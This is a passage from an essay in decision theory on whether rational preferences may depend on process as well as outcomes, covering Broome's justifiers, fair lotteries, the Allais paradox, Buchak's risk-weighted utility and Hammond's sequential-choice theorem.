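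Filipović grants that people can know their non-practical preferences fairly well. He adds that decision theory already uses something similar, because Savage's theory needs preferences among "constant acts", which lead to the same outcome whatever happens, and hardly any real act is like that. But he objects that Herb can have the right non-practical preferences too. Suppose Herb likes Fiat shares that he picked over Renault more than Volkswagen shares, and much more than Fiat shares that he picked over Volkswagen. He then passes Dreier's test but seems no more sensible than before.

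A Humean can answer part of this. Herb's only objective is supposed to be a higher return, and a Fiat share pays the same whatever else was on offer. Either he has inconsistent beliefs about returns, which a Humean can criticise, or he cares about something besides returns. The objection works only if Herb dislikes, for its own sake, owning Fiat shares that he chose over Volkswagen. A Humean could say that this Herb is odd rather than irrational, which is what she already says about people with other odd preferences.

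Dreier can't restore a constraint on what people do. If Herb lacks the preferences he needs, he can become consistent by revising a few opinions about situations that will never arise, and go on buying the same shares. Broome had already allowed for this, since he concluded that even a moderate Humean must accept any pattern of practical preferences. Broome and Dreier largely agree about what transitivity implies, but disagree about whether that is enough for a theory of practical reason. Dreier replies that whether an action is rational depends on the preferences behind it, and whether these are rational depends on the agent's other preferences, including the non-practical ones.

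Mamou argues that the test also does a poor job of identifying who has a good reason. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She chooses mountaineering over staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she chooses staying at home over Rome because, in Italy, the thought that she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Nothing in her story suggests that she prefers H(R) to mountaineering, so she appears to fail the test even though her reasons are as good as Maurice's.

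This seems to count only against testing the wrong option. Rome is the option that changes for Mauricette, so we should split Rome, which gives the ranking R(M), mountaineering, home, R(H). She can then confirm that she prefers R(M) to home, and mountaineering to R(H). Mamou expects a reply like this and objects that agents would have to check a great many imaginary comparisons. With five options there would be 20 items and 190 pairs, only 10 of them practical. That is a fair objection to using the test as a procedure, though nobody checks all their ordinary preferences for transitivity either.

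Mamou's other case, Alanis, is harder to answer. She resembles Mauricette but also prefers H(R) to mountaineering. She therefore passes the original test, but only by luck, because that preference doesn't explain her choices. Dreier wanted to know whether an agent cares about the relation between an option and what she turned down, and we can't fully determine that from a list of her preferences.

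The distinction between practical and non-practical preferences also separates some of the earlier examples. Ana's preference is practical because she can choose between honest bargaining and the lie at the same moment. The garden-party guest would like to be given the best chair but won't take it. His preference between those two ways of getting the chair is non-practical, because he can't choose to be given it. Preferences about process are therefore much easier to find in choices between acts than in Sen's menu-dependent and chooser-dependent cases.

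### Properties, and the assumption of a complete description

Philip Pettit proposed in 1991 that we look at why people want things. In Mamou's example, John wants to see a film tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, who wants to spend the evening with him. Going to the film is a single prospect with one property that John likes and another that he doesn't. Pettit thinks that properties like these move people, and that decision theory leaves them out by assigning attitudes to whole prospects. According to Baccelli and Mongin, the philosopher Lara Buchak drew from Pettit's discussion the rule that outcomes differ if and only if they differ in some property that the agent desires or dislikes.

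This works well for Ana's case, since she dislikes the property "obtained by a lie". Properties also recur, which gives them an advantage over labels of the form "a when b was the alternative". If cowardice matters to Maurice, we would expect it to matter when he decides whether to report a dangerous colleague, and we could check. But the rule is a weak limit on redescription, because Herb dislikes the property "chosen over Volkswagen". Baccelli and Mongin also doubt that we can apply the rule independently of asking what the agent prefers, since the properties are her reasons for preferring one outcome to another. According to Mamou, Pettit himself took the problem to show that decision theory depends on everyday psychology to determine when two outcomes are the same. That might help us explain choices, but it gives us no grounds for calling any of them irrational.

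Mamou's own reply is that Broome asks decision theory to do something outside its scope, since the theory assumes a description that already contains everything relevant to the agent. Maurice can't claim that the list with three options and the list with four are both complete in this sense. He is irrational if the three-option list is complete, but not if the four-option list is. Mamou argues that moderate Humeanism concerns preferences over a given list, so it neither permits nor forbids splitting the options, and Broome's argument doesn't affect it.

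This prevents one form of cheating, redescribing the options after someone has pointed out the circle, but it doesn't do much about an agent who was sincere from the start. Filipović observes that Herb would include the rejected share in his description, since it is highly relevant to him, and the complete list would then make him consistent. Mamou leaves the question of which descriptions are acceptable to a separate theory of representation, which doesn't exist yet, and he concedes that an argument against Humeans might succeed there. Broome could ask his question again at that stage.

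One of Mamou's examples seems to support Broome. Psychologists told people that a disease was expected to kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a 1/3 chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described by the number who would die, most preferred a 1/3 chance that nobody would die to 400 certain deaths. Decision theorists usually call this inconsistent. Mamou notes that they can do so only if "200 are saved" and "400 die" describe the same outcome, and a subject who cared about the wording could insist that they don't. Nearly everyone would tell him that he shouldn't care about the wording, which amounts to a requirement of indifference.

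### Who says what counts as a justification

Anyone who follows Broome has to say which differences are justifiers, and Filipović doubts that this can be done without circularity. He changes Maurice's story to remove cowardice. If Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. He has no documentary about Rome, so he would feel silly only when mountaineering was the alternative. Whether this feeling is a justifier depends on whether it makes staying at home worse. Filipović argues that we can hardly decide that without first deciding whether Maurice may reasonably treat the two ways of staying at home as different, which is what the justifier was meant to settle. If feeling silly counts as a justifier, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of certain pairings doesn't. If feeling silly doesn't count, Maurice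 may wonder why he should give up something he cares about to satisfy an axiom.

Baccelli and Mongin find an ambiguity in the phrase "makes it rational". In a thin sense, a preference is rational if it fits with the agent's other attitudes, so a guest's polite preference is rational if the guest accepts a norm of politeness. In a thick sense, its rationality also depends on whether politeness was appropriate in the situation, or even on what justifies politeness as an institution. Broome needs the thick sense, because in the thin sense Herb's preference counts as rational and the problem returns. Baccelli and Mongin note that most decision theory uses only the thin sense. They would rather individuate outcomes by the agent's actual preferences, and use Broome's principle as a charitable guess when we can't find out what those are.

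One objection to measuring justifiers by goodness comes from José Luis Bermúdez, who argues in *Decision Theory and Rationality* that a decision theory about betterness can't guide action because people can't use the betterness relation directly in their practical reasoning. Maurice has only his own opinion about whether a cowardly holiday is worse. Broome can reply that the same is true of any standard a person might get wrong. People have to rely on their evidence, for example, but we still treat truth as a standard for belief. Still, if Maurice is mistaken about what is cowardly, he seems misinformed rather than inconsistent.

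Filipović thinks that every attempt to limit redescription will meet one of two difficulties. If the agent's own interests decide what counts as an outcome, the same interests both divide up the outcomes and rank them. An agent who ranks Fiat high in one place and low in another will always have some reason for doing so, and that reason will also justify splitting Fiat into two outcomes. If something other than the agent's interests decides, we need a further theory of what people may care about, and rationality is no longer only a matter of consistency. Broome would accept this second result, since it is his conclusion.

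Filipović proposes instead that we stop splitting outcomes and give up the idea that transitivity applies everywhere. On this view, Maurice's preferences are intransitive but reasonable, and transitivity could still be binding in other domains, such as Herb's investments. This lets us describe the options in the ordinary way, but we then have to decide where transitivity applies. It is natural to exempt holidays, because turning down a challenge can matter to a person, but not shares, because it shouldn't matter which other share was on the list. Broome asks for these same judgements when he asks for a justifier, so the proposal doesn't avoid them.

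### Where Broome and Sen part

Broome and Sen agree that we can't show someone is inconsistent from her choices alone, and that the way an outcome came about can belong in its description, but they disagree about what follows for the axioms. Sen took the polite guest to show that a reasonable person can violate alpha, so that alpha is not a requirement of reason by itself. Broome allows no exceptions to transitivity. According to Filipović, he regards the transitivity of goodness as a matter of logic, so when a reasonable person seems to violate it, he infers that we have described the outcomes badly. Sen also kept the idea of maximising, by moving to comprehensive outcomes, so the two views are closer than this may suggest. But he made that move to give a better account of what people value, and he had no need to protect an axiom.

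Sen and Broome also look to different things outside the agent's choices. Sen looks to objectives, values and norms, which may be the agent's own, while Broome's standard is outside the agent too. Suppose the man who switches from apple pie to brownies when crème caramel is available sincerely lives by a rule that tells him to. His rule answers Sen's question about the aim or norm behind the switch. Broome would also ask whether the crème caramel makes the brownies better or the pie worse. If it does neither, the man ought to be indifferent to its presence, and no ranking then fits his choices, however sincere he is.

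Broome and Sen can both accept Ana's preference for honest bargaining, but Broome can do so only if an undiscovered lie with no effects makes a purchase worse or otherwise gives her a reason to prefer the honest one. A critic who denied that she has such a reason could use Broome's test to call her irrational. The same critic would have to argue against Sen that honesty is not a value she may hold.

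## Fair lotteries and the cost of richer outcome descriptions

Preferences about process can also concern chance. Many people think a fair lottery is the right way to decide who gets something that two people want and can't share. This preference conflicts with the independence axiom, unlike the preferences of Ana, Maurice and the polite guest.

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina described a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright.

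Another economist, Peter Diamond, had raised the same problem in 1967 as an objection to John Harsanyi. Harsanyi had assumed that individual and social preferences both satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. He concluded that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Suppose two people want the same indivisible good, whoever gets it has a utility of 1 and the other has 0, and both count equally. Giving the good to either person yields a total of 1, and tossing a coin for it yields an expected total of 1, so Harsanyi's formula ranks all three options equally. Diamond thought society should prefer the coin toss because it gives both people a chance. He therefore rejected independence as a condition on social preferences, though not on individual ones.

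### A toss that beats both of its prizes

Suppose the mother has outcome-only utility. She doesn't mind which child has the treat, so let u be 1 in either case. The toss then has an expected utility of 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 1 = 1, the same as giving the treat to Abigail. If u is instead 1 when Abigail has the treat and 0.8 when Benjamin has it, the toss has an expected utility of 0.9, which is less than the utility of giving it to Abigail. No choice of numbers can represent her preference for the toss over giving the treat to either child, because the average of two numbers can't exceed both of them.

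We can get the same result from independence without numbers. The mother is indifferent between "Abigail gets it" and "Benjamin gets it". If we mix each of these half and half with "Benjamin gets it", one mixture is the coin toss and the other is Benjamin getting the treat. Independence requires her to be indifferent between the mixtures, but she prefers the toss.

The obvious repair is to list "Abigail gets it by a fair toss" separately from "Abigail gets it outright", and likewise for Benjamin. If the toss outcomes are worth 1.2 and the outright ones 1, the toss has an expected utility of 1.2, so she prefers it. These utilities also determine how much she would risk for fairness. If there were a 10% chance that the dog would eat the treat while she looked for a coin, the toss would still be worth 0.9 · 1.2 = 1.08. At 20% it would be worth 0.96, and she would give the treat to one of the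 children without a toss.

As with Ana's lie, we can set aside the toss's side effects, such as preventing a quarrel, so that the final outcome is the same with or without the toss. Broome accepts redescriptions of this kind because he thinks fairness can justify a preference.

### Acts that cannot exist

The repair creates a problem for the theorem behind the formula. In Savage's theory, an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and the agent must have preferences over every possible assignment. Broome calls this the rectangular field assumption.

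With two states (heads and tails) and four outcomes, there are 4² = 16 ways to assign an outcome to each state, but the mother could carry out only four of them. She can give the treat to Abigail outright, give it to Benjamin outright, toss the coin with heads for Abigail, or toss it with heads for Benjamin. One of the twelve impossible assignments yields "Abigail gets it by a fair toss" on both heads and tails, but then Benjamin had no chance, so the toss wasn't fair. Another yields "Abigail gets it outright" on heads and "Benjamin gets it outright" on tails, but then the coin decides who gets the treat, so neither child gets it outright.

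Adding a second coin doesn't help, because a state in Savage's sense settles how every coin lands. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem has a similar problem, because it requires preferences over all lotteries on the set of outcomes, including the one that yields "Abigail gets it by a fair toss" with probability 1.

Without the impossible acts, the mother's choices no longer determine her utilities, because her preferences about the toss depend only on the average utility of its two outcomes. A utility of 1.2 for each outcome fits her preferences over the four possible acts, but so do utilities of 2 if Abigail wins and 0.4 if she loses, which would mean that the mother badly wants Abigail to win.

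Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, credit Broome himself with noticing this tension. One could reply that the mother can have preferences about impossible acts, just as Dreier's agents have preferences they could never act on. But Maurice only has to imagine a holiday at home when mountaineering isn't on offer, which could easily happen, whereas the mother would have to imagine a fair toss that Benjamin couldn't win.

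Another possible reply is that only the proof needs the assumption, and that an agent can maximise expected utility without it. The mother does so over the four acts open to her. This seems right, but anyone who thinks, as constructivists do, that utilities only summarise preferences must then give up the claim that her preferences fix her utilities up to a choice of zero and unit.

### Letting what might have been count

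Bradley and Stefánsson respond by switching to Richard Jeffrey's theory, which doesn't make the rectangular field assumption. In this theory agents have preferences over propositions, and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition A is the average desirability of the possible worlds in which A is true, weighted by how probable each world is given A:

Des(A) = Des(w₁) · Prob(w₁ | A) + Des(w₂) · Prob(w₂ | A) + …

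The formula uses only ways in which A could come true, so nobody has to rank a fair toss that one child can't win.

Bradley and Stefánsson's main example is a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who have equal claims to it. Most of us would find it less bad that Bob gets the kidney and Ann dies if a fair lottery had decided between them. Jeffrey's theory doesn't allow for this automatically. If "Bob gets the kidney" is equally desirable with or without a lottery, and so is "Ann gets the kidney", then the lottery's desirability is again an average of the two and can't exceed both. We could add "in a fair lottery" to the description, but Bradley and Stefánsson think a label is not enough. They want an account of how the lottery makes the result fair.

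For this they use counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something else had been true. Each possibility in their model specifies both what actually happens and what would have happened had, say, the coin landed the other way. Suppose the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney. With some invented numbers, we might have:

- Bob gets it, but Ann would have got it on tails: 1.2
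- Bob gets it, and he would also have got it on tails: 1

If the same values apply when Ann gets the kidney, the lottery has a desirability of 0.5 · 1.2 + 0.5 · 1.2 = 1.2, against 1 for giving the kidney to either patient outright. The result is fairer because the loser would have won if the coin had landed differently. Bradley and Stefánsson show that preferences like these can satisfy all of Jeffrey's axioms.

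Richer outcome descriptions give up separability, the condition that the value of what happens in one state doesn't depend on what would have happened in another. The independence axiom and Savage's sure-thing principle are both versions of this condition. Paul Samuelson defended it in 1952 by arguing that heads and tails can't both come up, so what one would bring shouldn't "contaminate" our choice about the other.

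Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this argument relies on a different assumption, ethical actualism, under which only what actually happens matters. Suppose someone would rather give Bob the kidney outright than toss a coin for it, and would rather toss a coin than give it to Ann outright. This ranking is compatible with separability. But if the coin lands heads and Ann gets the kidney, this person may still think it better that Bob would have got it on tails, which violates ethical actualism. Given the rest of Jeffrey's theory, an agent's preferences take the form of expected utility exactly when they satisfy both separability and ethical actualism.

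They also argue that separability requires unreasonable beliefs, because in their framework it implies that learning one counterfactual should not change our beliefs about the others. Suppose exactly one of two boxes contains a prize, and I am about to open one when somebody tells me that I would win if I opened the other. I should infer that mine is empty. Similarly, someone who learns that heads would give the treat to Abigail will probably suspect that tails would give it to Benjamin.

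Jeffrey's theory has its own drawbacks. In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, Mongin and Baccelli (2020) discuss a later book in which Bradley builds on the theory. They point out that the theory's representation theorem, which Ethan Bolker proved, requires every proposition to be endlessly divisible into more specific ones. Different pairs of probability and desirability functions can also fit the same preferences, so the theory doesn't fully separate what an agent believes from what she wants. The philosopher James Joyce solved the second problem by starting from the agent's judgements of probability as well as her preferences, but Mongin and Baccelli regard that as a departure from the main tradition, which derives beliefs from preferences alone. These limitations are serious, but Savage's theory also needs infinitely many states, and endless divisibility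 is at least not a contradiction.

### Allais and regret

The French economist Maurice Allais raised a more famous objection to independence in 1953. We can present his two choices using a random draw of one ball from an urn of 100 numbered balls. The prizes are in millions of French francs.

| Lottery | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Q1 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
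| P2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Q2 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The agent first chooses between P1 and Q1, and then between P2 and Q2. P1 yields 100 million for certain, while Q1 offers a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million, and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second choice, P2 offers an 11% chance of 100 million and Q2 a 10% chance of 500 million. Allais thought it reasonable to choose P1 and then Q2.

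No utility function on sums of money allows this. An expected utility maximiser chooses P1 over Q1 only if

u(100) > 0.10 · u(500) + 0.89 · u(100) + 0.01 · u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 · u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 · u(100) > 0.10 · u(500) + 0.01 · u(0).

If we compare P2 with Q2 and subtract 0.89 · u(0) from both sides, we get the same inequality. So anyone who chooses P1 should also choose P2. The table shows that the lotteries within each pair differ only on balls 1 to 11, where the second pair is the same as the first.

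According to Baccelli and Mongin, Allais gave two reasons for his choices. The first is that a certain fortune is worth protecting against even a very small chance of getting nothing, whereas in Q2 the chooser will probably get nothing anyway. The second is that an extra 1% chance of getting nothing matters less in Q2, where it raises the chance from 89% to 90%, than in Q1, where it raises it from zero to 1%.

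The redescription adds regret to the outcomes. Someone who chooses Q1 and draws ball 11 gave up a certain 100 million and will feel terrible, but someone who chooses Q2 and draws the same ball knows that P2 would probably have yielded nothing too. We therefore list "0 with regret" for Q1 and "0 without regret" for Q2.

Let u be 0 for nothing, 1 for 100 million and 1.5 for 500 million. Without regret, Q1 is worth 0.15 + 0.89 = 1.04, which is more than P1. If regret costs 5, Q1 falls to 0.99 and the agent chooses P1. In the second choice, Q2 is worth 0.15 and P2 only 0.11, so he chooses Q2, as Allais recommended. On these figures regret has to cost more than 4, or four times what 100 million is worth to him, because it occurs only 1% of the time. (If 500 million were worth only slightly more than 1.1, a small amount of regret would be enough.)

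An outcome-only agent can take a painful feeling of regret into account, just as it can Ana's bad conscience. The Allais choices therefore support process-dependent preferences only if the agent would mind having passed up a guaranteed prize even if doing so caused no painful feeling. The mother's case, which concerns fairness, is better evidence for such preferences, because we can assume that nobody's feelings depend on whether she tossed the coin.

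### Three defects in the redescriptions

Baccelli and Mongin think that redescriptions of outcomes typically have at least one of three defects, and that principles like Broome's justifiers don't address any of them.

One defect of the regret redescription is that it changes only the result of ball 11. An agent who chooses P1 and then draws one of balls 1 to 10 has missed out on 500 million and may regret that too. Whether regret favours P1 overall depends on how these regrets compare, and a table with only one altered entry doesn't show that.

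Another problem is logical triviality, an objection Baccelli and Mongin also make to relabelling the polite guest's slices. The sure-thing principle says that if two acts have the same outcomes in some states, changing those shared outcomes shouldn't change which act is better. After the redescription, Q1 and Q2 no longer match on ball 11, so the principle doesn't apply to the two choices and permits what Allais chose without explaining it.

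Baccelli and Mongin call the remaining defect theoretical insularity. Economists have developed detailed theories of regret, disappointment and menu-dependent choice, and a redescription that mentions any of these ought to work when we spell it out using the relevant theory. Baccelli and Mongin also use this requirement to test for the other two defects.

Baccelli and Mongin conclude that property alpha survives Sen's examples, but only trivially. For the cake, they use Bossert and Suzumura's model of norms and restrict alpha to the slices a guest may take. Slice y is off limits on the plate of two, so the restricted condition doesn't apply to it. For the invitation to tea, they use Bossert's model, in which an option is a set of possible outcomes. Before the host mentions cocaine, "tea" covers both tea in a house where people use cocaine and tea in one where they don't. Afterwards it covers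 only the former. A single ranking now explains both of the guest's choices, but alpha doesn't apply here either, because the tea on the first menu is a different option from the tea on the second.

For Allais, they find a dilemma. One theory of regret tells the agent to find the largest regret each option could cause and to choose the option for which it is smallest. With our numbers, the largest regret from P1 is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, when he misses the 500 million, and the largest from Q1 is 1 − 0 = 1. So he chooses P1. But the comparison between P2 and Q2 gives exactly the same two figures, so he also chooses P2. Theories that compare options ball by ball in this way satisfy the sure-thing principle and therefore can't reproduce Allais's choices. (One well-known regret theory can, but only by assuming that the two lotteries use separate draws.)

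Disappointment comes from comparing what an agent gets with what the same lottery might have given him. In a simplified version of a theory by David Bell, it depends on how far a prize falls short of the lottery's average payout. That average is 139 million for Q1 and 50 million for Q2, so getting nothing is more disappointing in Q1. Baccelli and Mongin say that this reproduces Allais's choices but violates the sure-thing principle, because the value of a prize depends on what other balls would have yielded.

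Their calculation for disappointment contains a slip, since it ranks each lottery by its worst result. By that rule the agent would choose P2 over Q2, because getting nothing when the average is 11 million is less disappointing than getting nothing when the average is 50 million. The conclusion holds if the agent averages over the results instead. Suppose any result below a lottery's average lowers his utility by 0.1. Then P1 is worth 1 and Q1 is worth 1.04 − 0.09 = 0.95, while P2 is worth 0.11 − 0.089 = 0.021 and Q2 is worth 0.15 − 0.09 = 0.06, so he chooses P1 over Q1 and Q2 over P2.

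This corrected calculation also helps the defender of redescription, because it is an expected utility calculation with "nothing, and disappointed" as one of the outcomes. It violates the sure-thing principle only if we describe the outcomes as sums of money. Mongin and Baccelli object that feelings belong in the evaluation of an outcome, not its description, and that working with utilities for items like "0 with regret" would be "utterly unpractical". That may be a good reason for economists to avoid the richer description, but it doesn't show that the description is wrong. The objection that arose for the mother is stronger. Someone certain to get nothing can't be disappointed by it, so no act yields "nothing, and disappointed" in every state.

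Mongin and Baccelli also consider two-stage versions of the lotteries. Let L be a lottery that pays 500 million with a probability of 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Q1 is then an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of 100 million, while Q2 is an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of nothing. Someone who reaches L and loses has missed the same prize in the same draw either way. Mongin and Baccelli think that what happened earlier no longer matters at this point, so regret makes no more sense in one case than in the other. But the agent who reached L through Q1 also turned down a certain 100 million, and this is still true after the first draw. Insisting that he ignore it assumes that he shouldn't care about the path he took, as would insisting that the mother ignore her coin toss once she knows who won.

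Baccelli and Mongin don't think redescription always fails, and they are more sympathetic to it in Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle, where people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. It works better there because it also redescribes the states of the world and slightly changes the expected utility rule itself.

### Richer utilities or a different rule

In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, Schwarz considers the dispute largely verbal. Economists want to derive results such as the law of demand, which they can do if people have stable utilities for material goods however they acquire them. Philosophers mostly want a general account of how to act on one's goals and beliefs, so they need utility to represent everything the agent ultimately cares about. In this second sense of utility, including fairness or regret does not "redescribe" the outcomes, because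 a list of material goods was never the correct description of them.

Schwarz therefore rejects substantive limits, including Broome's, on how finely we describe outcomes. Suppose someone prefers x to y when reason requires indifference, and will pay to get x. If we have to treat x and y as one outcome, we will say that she fails to maximise expected utility when she pays. Schwarz thinks it more accurate to say that she acts in line with her desires and that her desire for x over y is irrational. He accepts that any behaviour will then fit expected utility theory, because we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way.

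Lara Buchak has developed an alternative that keeps money as the outcome and changes the rule. Her agents have a risk function r as well as probabilities and utilities. For a lottery with two prizes, where p is the probability of the better one, the risk-weighted value is

u(worse) + r(p) · [u(better) − u(worse)].

With more prizes, each improvement over the next-worse prize is weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to improvements that she might not get. With the same utilities as before, P1 is worth 1 and Q1 is worth 0.99² · 1 + 0.10² · 0.5 = 0.9851. P2 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and Q2 is worth 0.10² · 1.5 = 0.015. This agent therefore makes Allais's choices, P1 over Q1 and Q2 over P2, without feeling any regret.

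In 2015 the philosopher Richard Pettigrew showed how to rewrite Buchak's theory with the ordinary expected utility rule and a richer utility function. One simple way is to subtract 0.0549 from the utility of every prize in Q1, as the disutility of having taken that gamble. The expected utility of Q1 then falls from 1.04 to 0.9851, the same value as in Buchak's theory. We can do the same for every other lottery, and the agent then counts as an expected utility maximiser who dislikes risk.

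Buchak had already argued in a 2013 book against what she calls global redescriptions, which put features of the whole gamble into each of its outcomes. According to Schwarz, part of her complaint is that unlimited redescription makes expected utility theory trivial. The example supports her, since we could produce any ranking of lotteries by choosing a suitable reduction for each one. In Buchak's own theory, 100 million is worth 1 in every gamble, and one risk function has to fit all of an agent's choices, so those choices could contradict the theory.

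Pettigrew's version avoids this triviality if he allows only reductions that match some risk function, but its content then comes from that restriction and not from the expected utility rule. Schwarz is happy with this, since he would rather restrict the utilities than change the rule. He finds Buchak's theory too narrow for his own purposes, because people care about many things besides risk.

Bradley and Stefánsson point out that in Buchak's theory a lottery can never be worth more than its best prize. If the mother values either child having the treat at 1, the toss is worth 1 + r(0.5) · (1 − 1) = 1, whatever her risk function r. Buchak's theory can therefore account for Allais's choices with only money in the outcomes, but to account for the mother's preference for the toss, it would also have to count "by a fair toss" as part of what the child gets.

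## Sequential choice and money pumps as arguments for outcome-only utility

So far independence has been a condition on single choices between lotteries. A defender of the mother's coin toss can reject it, or satisfy it by adding fairness to the outcomes. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), the economist Peter Hammond derived independence from how an agent should act when a decision comes in several stages. His argument is probably the strongest positive case for ignoring process.

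Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, complains that decision theorists usually treat a decision with several stages as a single choice of a complete plan, whereas real people can change their minds along the way. An agent who violates expected utility theory may therefore make a plan and later abandon it, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. She may also get different results from the same opportunities if they come in a different order. It seems better for her to consider, at each stage, only the results she can still reach. Nothing she does now will change the past, so her reasons for choosing one option over another presumably lie in what follows.

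### Hammond's theorem

A decision tree has decision nodes, where the agent chooses, chance nodes, where a random event with known probabilities settles what happens next, and terminal nodes, each with a consequence attached. Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, summarises the three axioms of the 1988 theorem:

1. Unrestricted domain: the agent has some way of behaving in every finite tree that one can build from a given set of consequences. (The trees leave out chance branches with a probability of zero.)
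2. Consistency in subtrees: at any decision node, she behaves as she would if the part of the tree from that node onwards were the whole tree.
3. Consequentialist choice: the results of her behaviour depend only on which lotteries over consequences the tree makes available. Two trees that offer the same lotteries lead to the same results.

The axioms are stated without reference to preferences, but an agent who satisfies them behaves as if she had a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence. If her behaviour also varies continuously with the probabilities, she maximises expected utility.

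Maurice's holidays show how the axioms rule out cycles. In choices between two options, he takes home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home. He must also choose something when all three are on offer, so suppose he stays at home. Now suppose he chooses in two stages, where he can either take Rome at once or go on to choose between home and mountaineering. The same three results are available, so by consequentialist choice he must end up at home, which means picking home over mountaineering at the second stage. But by consistency in subtrees he must choose there as he would if those were his only two options, so he takes mountaineering. We get the same contradiction if he picks Rome or mountaineering from all three. Similar reasoning gives alpha, the condition that Sen's polite guest violates.

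For independence, take the traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and likes Amsterdam least:

```
                      +-- heads --> she chooses Cardiff or Bangkok
Tree 1:  coin toss ---+
                      +-- tails --> Amsterdam

                      +-- coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam
Tree 2:  she chooses -+
                      +-- coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam
```

If the coin lands heads in Tree 1, she faces a choice between Cardiff and Bangkok. Consistency in subtrees means she chooses as if there had been no toss, so she takes Cardiff. Her choice therefore gives her an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, when she could have had an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. Tree 2 offers exactly these two lotteries. Consequentialist choice means she must get the same result there, so she picks the toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, as independence requires.

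The argument assumes twice that only consequences matter. First, after heads, neither the toss nor the trip to Amsterdam she might have had makes a difference to her choice. Second, in the move from Tree 1 to Tree 2, she doesn't care whether she decides before or after the coin lands. Both assumptions seem right for choices between holidays.

These axioms seem less obviously right for the mother. Suppose Benjamin gets the treat on tails, and on heads she chooses which child gets it. She has no preference between the children, so consistency in subtrees implies that either choice is acceptable after heads. Her preference for the toss then conflicts with the axioms, as it did with independence. She would object that she is not indifferent after heads, because Abigail has won the toss and giving the treat to Benjamin would cheat her.

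Hammond replies that the consequence at the end of a path summarises everything ethically relevant that happened along it, so the theorem leaves more room for preferences about process than its name suggests. He complains that critics have failed to see how many objections the theory can meet by widening what counts as a consequence. His consequences can therefore be comprehensive outcomes in Sen's sense, rather than final outcomes, and "Abigail gets it after winning a fair toss" and "Benjamin gets it although Abigail won" can both count as consequences.

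But this answer makes the unrestricted domain axiom hard to satisfy, because the axiom requires behaviour to be defined in every tree built from the chosen consequences, including one that has no toss but ends in "Abigail gets it after winning a fair toss". The mother's case raised the same problem of impossible acts for Savage. In a later version of the theorem, Hammond lets the possible consequences differ between states of the world, which removes some impossible combinations. It doesn't seem to remove all of them, since an act could still pair "Abigail wins a fair toss" on heads with "Abigail gets it outright" on tails.

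If we keep only the possible trees, the axioms apply to fewer comparisons. Once the traveller's consequences record whether she decided before or after the toss, Trees 1 and 2 no longer offer the same lotteries, so consequentialist choice doesn't require her to decide the same way in both. The theorem implies outcome-only utility only if we first restrict consequences to final outcomes, which Hammond doesn't do.

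### Tossing the coin again

A well-known objection concerns a mother who prefers to toss a coin for a treat but describes the result only by which child gets it. She tosses the coin and it lands heads, so Abigail wins. The mother can now give Abigail the treat or toss again. Before the toss, she preferred tossing to giving Abigail the treat outright. If she would have paid a penny for the first toss, she should now pay a penny for a second, and then for a third. After a hundred tosses she has lost £1 and neither child has the treat.

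Machina replied in 1989 that this argument assumes what it is meant to prove. It treats her choice after the toss as if the toss had never happened, which again assumes consistency in subtrees. Someone who cares about risks as well as results can hold that a risk she has already run still matters, roughly as what you ate for lunch affects what you want for dinner. Benjamin's mother values the chance he has already had.

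We can write this down with a utility function on trajectories. As before, let the treat be worth 1 if she gives it outright and 1.2 if it goes to the winner of the toss she announced. Suppose it is worth only 0.9 if she has disregarded a toss. After heads, giving the treat to Abigail completes a trajectory worth 1.2, while tossing again leads to 0.9 minus a penny, whoever wins. So she gives it to Abigail, as she knew beforehand she would, and never pays for a second toss.

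Critics object that this lets past possibilities affect a present choice. When the mother decides after heads, tails can no longer happen, so Benjamin's lost chance looks like a sunk cost. The objection relies on what Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach. The principle explains why it is a mistake to sit through a dull film because the ticket was expensive. The money was meant to buy an enjoyable evening, and staying won't provide one.

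The mother's case seems different, because the past toss determines which of her present options is fair. Honouring the toss still serves the aim she had when she tossed the coin. Promises work the same way. If you promised a friend who has since died that you would look after her garden, the promise is in the past, but because of it, you keep your word by weeding the garden now. A critic who dismisses all such facts because they are past has to say that nobody has any reason to keep a promise apart from the effects on people's minds and the world. Some people accept that, but it is a view about promises, and they can't defend it just by pointing out that the past is over.

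Gustafsson accepts separability and still sides with the mother. He counts everything the agent cares about as part of a final outcome, so Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different final outcomes if fairness is a rational concern. On this account, the mother's options after heads differ in fairness, and she is responding to that difference rather than to a branch of the tree that can no longer be reached. Machina and Gustafsson therefore agree about whom she should give the treat to, but disagree about whether fairness belongs to the outcome or to the rest of the tree. An agent with outcome-only utility, in the narrower sense from Sen's distinction, could not take fairness into account either way.

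### Resolute choice

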